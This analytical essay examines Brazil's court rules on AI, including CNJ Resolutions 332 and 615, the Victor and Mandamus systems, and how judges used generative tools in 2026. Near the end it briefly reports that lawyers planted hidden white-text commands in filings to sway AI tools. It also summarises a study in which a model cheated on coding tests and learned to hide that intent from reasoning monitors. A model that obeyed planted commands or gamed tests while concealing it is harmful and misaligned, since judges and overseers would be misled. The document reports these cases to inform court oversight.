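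Article 19 has the strictest rule on explainability. When a court chooses a technique for a system that helps draft judicial decisions, its main criterion must be the explanation of the steps that led to the result. The judge must also be able to supervise the system. Read literally, the rule means that a court should prefer a model whose steps it can explain to a slightly more accurate black box.

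Hartmann Peixoto gives this rule one line, describing an AI system's result as an element of the necessary explanation. But a judge may cite that result when giving reasons for a decision without explaining how the system reached it, which the litigant still needs to know. He does not discuss the loss of accuracy either, although the same handbook praises deep learning and warns that people often cannot explain how algorithms reach their results. He also does not address who should receive the explanation. Souza assumes that courts must give it to the public, but article 19 does not name a recipient.

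### Criminal cases

Article 23 discourages the use of AI in criminal cases, especially to suggest predictive decisions, but as Souza notes, it does not ban it. Courts may still use AI to sort files, help calculate sentences and time limits, and check for repeat offending. A model used to check for repeat offending must not suggest a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without it. Hartmann Peixoto attributes this caution to cases of prejudice abroad and adds that the exceptions show AI's possible benefits.

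The safeguard for defendants is hard to apply because once a judge has seen the result, nobody knows what she would have decided without it. A court could test this by having judges record a provisional decision before seeing the result, but the resolution does not require it.

Hartmann Peixoto and Coutinho had cited a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that complicates the case for caution. It compared an algorithm with judges who decided whether to detain defendants before trial in New York City between 2008 and 2013. At the judges' detention rate, the algorithm would have reduced crime by 24.7 per cent. At the judges' crime rate, it would have detained 41.9 per cent fewer people and 40.8 per cent fewer African Americans. These are estimates, because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. But they suggest that avoiding prediction also causes harm, which Hartmann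 Peixoto's comment on article 23 leaves out.

### Accountability on paper and in practice

Article 25 requires courts to report who is responsible for a system, what it cost, what results they intended and achieved, how well it performs and how it might go wrong. Article 26 provides for investigating and, where appropriate, punishing anyone who develops or uses AI in breach of the resolution. Article 27 requires courts to report all adverse events to the CNJ. Hartmann Peixoto comments on all three in a single sentence, welcoming detailed accountability as a way to ensure a positive impact. He does not connect them with his own idea of shared responsibility.

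Amorim compared the resolution with later CNJ rules, official reports and court announcements. More than three years after the resolution was adopted, she found no report of an audit of any court's AI system. The CNJ had not set rules for audits or certification. It had not defined an adverse event, set a deadline for reporting one or created a register. It formally dissolved the working group in 2022 without appointing another body to enforce the rules. She concludes that the resolution resembles a letter of intent more than a binding regulation.

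Her claim that the resolution provides for no sanctions is overstated, since article 26 mentions punishment. But the article names no penalty, investigator or procedure, so the practical difference is small. Courts may also have carried out audits without reporting them, though private audits would do little for transparency. She is unlikely to have been biased against the resolution, since one of its drafters supervised her critical study.

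The CNJ compiles the public list of AI projects required by article 11 from courts' answers to a yearly questionnaire and does not check the answers. Amorim easily found tools that courts had announced by 2021 but were missing from the list in May 2022, including Radar in Minas Gerais and three systems in Rio Grande do Norte. The totals are also hard to reconcile. The Getulio Vargas Foundation found 64 projects in 47 courts by December 2020, while the CNJ counted 41 in 32 courts in 2021 and 111 in 53 courts a year later. The surveys may have defined AI differently, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

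Amorim proposes an ethics committee in each court, a national committee and an independent advisory council. She also supports Prado's 2022 proposal for a database of AI incidents, to which lawyers and litigants could report problems. This seems the most useful of her suggestions, because the people harmed by an error may be the first to notice it, and article 27 gives them no way to report it.

### Does Victor comply?

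As Amorim notes, CNJ resolutions do not bind the STF. The rules Hartmann Peixoto helped write therefore do not apply to Victor, the system he had helped build for that court. Researchers can still use them as a standard.

Morais and Silva (2022), in *Projeto Victor e MCDA-C*, examine whether Victor and a second Brazilian program comply with the Charter and the resolution. Morais sits on the editorial board of Hartmann Peixoto's handbook. The study uses published literature to examine the hypothesis that both programs comply only partly. Because it compares descriptions of Victor with the rules, it cannot show how the version inside the court behaves.

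Public information about Victor suggests that it complies with only part of the resolution. Its purpose is well known, and an analyst decides whether to accept each suggested theme, which fits articles 8 and 17. The STF falls short of article 25 because it does not regularly publish an account of Victor's performance. The explanation requirements in articles 8 and 19 are harder to apply, because suggesting a theme is a step towards a decision, not a draft of one. If they apply, the published versions of Victor fail to meet them, as they provide no explanation for individual appeals. The tests by Braz and colleagues and by Luz de Araujo and colleagues measure Victor's performance by document type and theme but do not compare its errors between groups of litigants, so they cannot replace the bias check in article 7.

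## Generative AI and new court rules, 2023–2026

Victor and the other tools that the CNJ had in mind in 2020 sort files or suggest labels. Generative AI produces text, so it can also draft the judgment. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat submitted *GPTs e Direito* to a law journal about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, they try to work out how generative AI will affect legal work in Brazil.

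### Curiosity and the case for a pause

The article opens with a March 2023 column in *Folha de São Paulo*, in which Antonio Prata wrote that innovation should slow down and that people should choose something like collars and muzzles for AI while they still could. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat answer that he overlooks human curiosity and creativity, which make a slowdown hard to believe in. They write that believing in a moratorium would mean denying humanity itself, but they do want people to study the risks.

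In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, and did not object to AI research in general. They also pointed to technologies that societies had held back, such as human cloning. Biologists are as curious as computer scientists, so curiosity alone does not prove that a pause is impossible.

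A better objection to a moratorium would be that a company that stops developing AI will fall behind those that continue, but the article does not raise it. Rejecting a moratorium also fits poorly with the article's next claim, that people can direct the development of AI towards helping human workers, because people who can direct it may also be able to slow it.

### Support and substitution

All work at DR.IA starts from the premise that AI supports people in legal tasks. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat consider the idea of AI replacing them harmful, because it sets people and machines in competition and hinders the development of good support. They concede that the distinction may look like a matter of wording, but expect pursuing support to have very different effects from pursuing replacement.

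The builder's aim affects a tool's design. A builder has a reason to show a clerk the passages that point to an appeal's theme if the tool is meant to help her find it, but not if it is meant to replace her. However, the court decides how to use the tool. If a program halves the time a task takes, the court can ask its staff to check more carefully, give them more cases or leave posts empty. Leaving posts empty replaces people with software, even if the software only supports the staff who remain. The article justifies its approach partly by Brazil's shortage of staff and money, and a court short of both will be tempted to leave posts empty.

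### Judicial logistics and Project Mandamus

Judicial logistics (logística jurisdicional) applies the idea of support to the problem of delay. Since 2018, a DR.IA project called JulIA has mapped the points in a case that add time without contributing to the decision. These include the wait for someone to find a defendant's address so that a summons can be served, but not the time a judge needs to weigh evidence. The researchers want AI to take on such tasks, especially those in which tired or inattentive people make mistakes that others must correct.

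Their example of a finished system is Mandamus, which UnB built with the state court of Roraima, in northern Brazil, between 2019 and 2021. It manages court orders that summon or notify people. The program assigns each order to a court officer, helps locate the officer and the recipient, and updates addresses. The officer can use it on a phone, print the order on a portable printer and serve it on the spot.

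In a footnote, Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat put the saving at 6 to 12 months of a case's average length. They do not explain how they reached this estimate. They set it beside a Brazilian average of more than ten years per case, for which they give no source either. On that figure, Mandamus would shorten the average case by 5 to 10 per cent:

6 months / 120 months = 5 per cent

12 months / 120 months = 10 per cent

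A faster summons shortens a case only if the next stage can keep up. Suppose officers completed the summons in 90 cases a month and the judge can decide 100. If the program raises the number of completed summonses to 130, she still decides 100, and the other 30 cases wait for her instead of for an officer. Comparing Roraima with a similar court that did not use the program would show how much of the time saved on the summons is lost at later stages.

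Judicial logistics is a sensible place for courts to start using AI, because it does not involve deciding cases. Mistakes in these tasks can still do harm, since a defendant whose summons goes to the wrong address may lose the case without having answered it.

### The "Lego" definition

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat define AI as systems meant to reproduce part of human cognitive activity by combining a dataset, algorithms and measurable results. They call this the "Lego" concept because the pieces, like the toy's, make sense only when someone fits them together. The definition makes dataset curation part of AI, which gives lawyers a reason to examine more than the algorithm.

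Victor fits it easily, with its labelled appeals, classifiers and F1 scores. ChatGPT fits less well because a court that subscribes to it cannot inspect the training data or ask experts to curate them, and there is no single correct judgment to compare a draft with. The court can still measure parts of the result, such as the share of cited precedents that exist and support the point. The article does not address this difficulty, though it warns that ready-made tools may remain unreliable because of factual errors, bias and privacy risks.

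A second version of the definition adds that AI's purpose is to support human action. This wording would exclude a program that rejected appeals without human involvement, even though such a program would need rules more than most.

### A forecast for legal work

The article's starting point for predicting which legal tasks will change most is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of the American labour market by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it. About 80 per cent of workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half were. Exposure tended to rise with pay. It was high for writing and programming, and low for work that depended on science or critical thinking. The measure does not distinguish tasks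 that a model helps with from tasks that it takes over.

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat then listed 45 legal activities, all of which they rated 2 out of 2 for dependence on data. They took off a point if an activity consisted mainly of applying scientific knowledge, and another if it consisted mainly of critical analysis:

likely impact = 2 − (1 if mainly scientific) − (1 if mainly critical)

Nineteen of the 45 tasks (42.2 per cent) kept both points, including tracking cases, spotting repeated cases and collecting debts. Deciding cases, writing legal opinions and filing appeals each lost at least one point. The article concludes that AI will not replace complex legal work at this first stage.

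The forecast that critical analysis will be least exposed therefore follows from the scoring rule, which deducts a point for it. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat do not say who scored the activities or whether a second person would have agreed. Some scores are surprising. For example, settling the interpretation of a legal text kept both points, which implies that it takes little critical thought. The list contains only activities that depend heavily on data, so the 42.2 per cent is not a share of all legal work. The researchers do call their results hypotheses, and they point out that Brazil lacks good data on legal occupations.

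Later evidence counts against the forecast. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira tested four language models on 105 questions from the written part of the Brazilian bar exam, in which candidates draft court documents and solve legal problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, averaged 7.93 out of 10 and passed all 21 exams. This does not show that the model could decide a case, because exam questions state the facts neatly, while a real case file may contain contradictions spread over hundreds of pages.

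Courts have nevertheless begun to use AI for work that the scoring rule had protected. At the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for federal law outside the Constitution, judges can use a system called Logos to prepare case reports and draft decisions. Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* that the court was about to train its justices on Logos in November 2026.

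### Resolution 615

The CNJ had written Resolution 332 for an earlier kind of tool. It replaced those rules with Resolution 615 (*Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*) after a new working group had studied generative AI and participants in a three-day public hearing had offered suggestions. The new resolution took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts a year to adapt their existing systems.

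Hartmann Peixoto's 2020 study had graded systems by impact, which Resolution 332 did not do. Resolution 615 has three classes of risk.

| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Tools whose results nobody can review; predicting crime from personal traits to justify a decision; ranking people to judge their rights or testimony; recognising emotions from biometric data | Courts may not develop or use them |
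| High | Weighing evidence; classifying facts as crimes; reaching conclusions on how the law applies to specific facts | Regular audits, constant monitoring and an impact assessment with public conclusions |
| Low | Sorting and summarising files; finding relevant precedents; transcribing hearings; drafting text on a judge's instructions | Registration and periodic review |

The ban on predicting crime is much stricter than the old rule, which only discouraged such uses. A court could not use a COMPAS score to justify a decision. Victor would probably count as low risk because its task is to find the precedent that fits an appeal.

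Drafting is harder to classify by risk. The risk is low if a judge decides a case and then asks the program for a text, but high if she asks it how the law applies to the facts. The two drafts may be identical, and an outsider cannot see whether the judge decided first. The distinction matters in practice because the CNJ forbids judges to use private or outside language models for high-risk tasks.

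Article 19 lets judges and staff use generative tools as support, preferably through access that the court provides and monitors. If the court has no suitable tool, they may use their own subscription, but they must take training, tell the court and not enter sealed data unless it is first anonymised or otherwise protected. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision. A court's internal system must automatically record any use of generative AI in drafting, but the judge may choose whether to mention it in the decision.

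That choice weakens the litigant's position. Article 33 still requires courts to tell the public about AI in plain language, but a general notice on a website may satisfy it, so a litigant who loses may never learn that a program drafted the judgment.

The CNJ improved on its old resolution by making explainability a principle of its own, as Junquilho had recommended, alongside the possibility of contesting results. But the definition calls for a clear understanding of how AI reaches its "decisions" only "whenever technically possible". This is weaker than Article 19 of the old resolution, which made explanation the main criterion for choosing a technique for drafting decisions. A court can now adopt a model that nobody can explain and cite technical limits. Article 22 also provides that explanations should serve people who work in the courts, and does not mention litigants.

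The rules on audit fill several of the gaps that Amorim found. A national committee must write an audit protocol. The resolution now defines adverse events and requires courts to report them within 72 hours. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar association and public prosecutors can read its impact assessment and petition the committee. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on that committee but no vote. The committee monitors compliance and can refer a case to a body with disciplinary powers, but it has no such powers itself.

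Progress has been slow. CNJ minutes (2025) show that in November 2025, eight months after the new rules, the committee was still asking courts to list their AI projects. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amends the resolution's text only on the committee's membership, raising the number of CNJ councillors from two to three and reserving a seat for the councillor in charge of personal data. For AI outside the courts, the Senate passed a general bill, 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

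### How judges use AI in 2026

Tribuna de Minas reported that Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the CNJ councillor who supervised the new rules, promised that "nobody will be judged by a robot". Keeping that promise depends on what happens in judges' offices.

AI is now in use in 94 per cent of judicial institutions, compared with 59 per cent of public bodies at federal and state level, according to a survey covered by Camargo (2026) in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*. The survey counted institutions, so it does not show how many judges use AI or for what. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports CNJ data showing that only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI. If that figure includes judges who never use AI, the share among those who do would be higher.

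Galf (2026) interviewed judges and their assistants about their methods for the *Folha* article *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a São Paulo judge, reads the case, decides it and only then asks Claude for a draft based on one of his earlier texts. He refuses to discuss the merits with the program beforehand because he thinks it would bias him. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, also in São Paulo, has written a long instruction for Google's Gemini that sets out his usual positions. In repetitive cases he sometimes enters only that instruction, and he and his staff then check the answer against the case file. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge, encourages her staff to avoid AI. She knows each assistant's weaknesses and where to look for mistakes, whereas an AI text can be well written even when its content is invented.

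All three take review seriously, but they review different things. Madeira Dezem can compare the draft with a decision he has already made. A judge who sees the program's proposal first has the harder task of noticing what it left out. Hartmann Peixoto's idea of support covers both methods and gives no reason to prefer one. Madeira Dezem's habit of deciding first would be a useful addition to it.

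Review sometimes fails. An assistant in a state court told Galf that AI had sharply increased a colleague's output but had also brought errors, because their superior did not check the work closely. The same assistant once found a judgment naming witnesses who had no part in the case, which the court corrected after a party complained. These anonymous accounts from a few offices cannot establish how common such errors are, but they show that a signature is poor evidence of review.

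Records can help only with tools that the court controls. The Minas Gerais state court has its own AI tool, which records the judge, the case and the commands. But an assistant at the court told Galf that his office still used ChatGPT and other private tools without telling the court. Resolution 615 allows private subscriptions only where the court has no suitable tool of its own, so this seems to break the rules, and the court's records would not show it.

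Some lawyers have hidden commands in court documents, for instance in white text, to make an AI tool favour their side. A judge who reads only the tool's summary would see nothing wrong. The CNJ approved a protocol against this in June 2026.

Much of AI's influence on a judgment comes before drafting begins. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that the CNJ's rules still leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reports that the Rio de Janeiro judges' school recommends AI for nearly every stage of preparing a decision, from summarising documents to organising evidence and structuring the reasons. The school tells judges to check every legal reference at its source and not to let a program present a party's allegation as a proven fact. But Resolution 615 classifies summarising as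 low risk, even though a judge who writes the whole judgment herself may never consider the claimant's best argument if the summary omits it.

The Amazonas state court has gone further than the CNJ on disclosure. Júnior (2026) reports in *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* that the court's judges voted in July 2026 to require a declaration whenever AI contributes to a decision or influences its content, with penalties up to disciplinary proceedings. The rule exempts spelling correction, translation and summaries made for organisation, so a poor summary could still go undeclared.

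### Can a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Article 32 of Resolution 615 entitles judges and staff to see the premises and method behind an AI result. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that is the obvious place to look. This reasoning is in plain language and often sounds like a lawyer's.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what mattered to its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. They then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated often. The experiments don't measure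 how often this would happen in legal work, but they show that a model's reasoning can look better without its behaviour improving much.

For a court, the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a model's output recommends rejecting a claim for damages and gives late filing as the reason. The judge can check the dates and the time limit. If the claim was late, she can adopt that reason as her own, and it justifies the decision regardless of how the model produced its recommendation.

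The program's written reason may still fail to explain its recommendation, which could have depended on the claimant's neighbourhood. If changing only the address changes the recommendation, the written reason was incomplete. The "Lego" definition calls for measurable results, which gives courts grounds to require such tests. Without them, a litigant who asks why the program recommended against her has only the program's own explanation to rely on.
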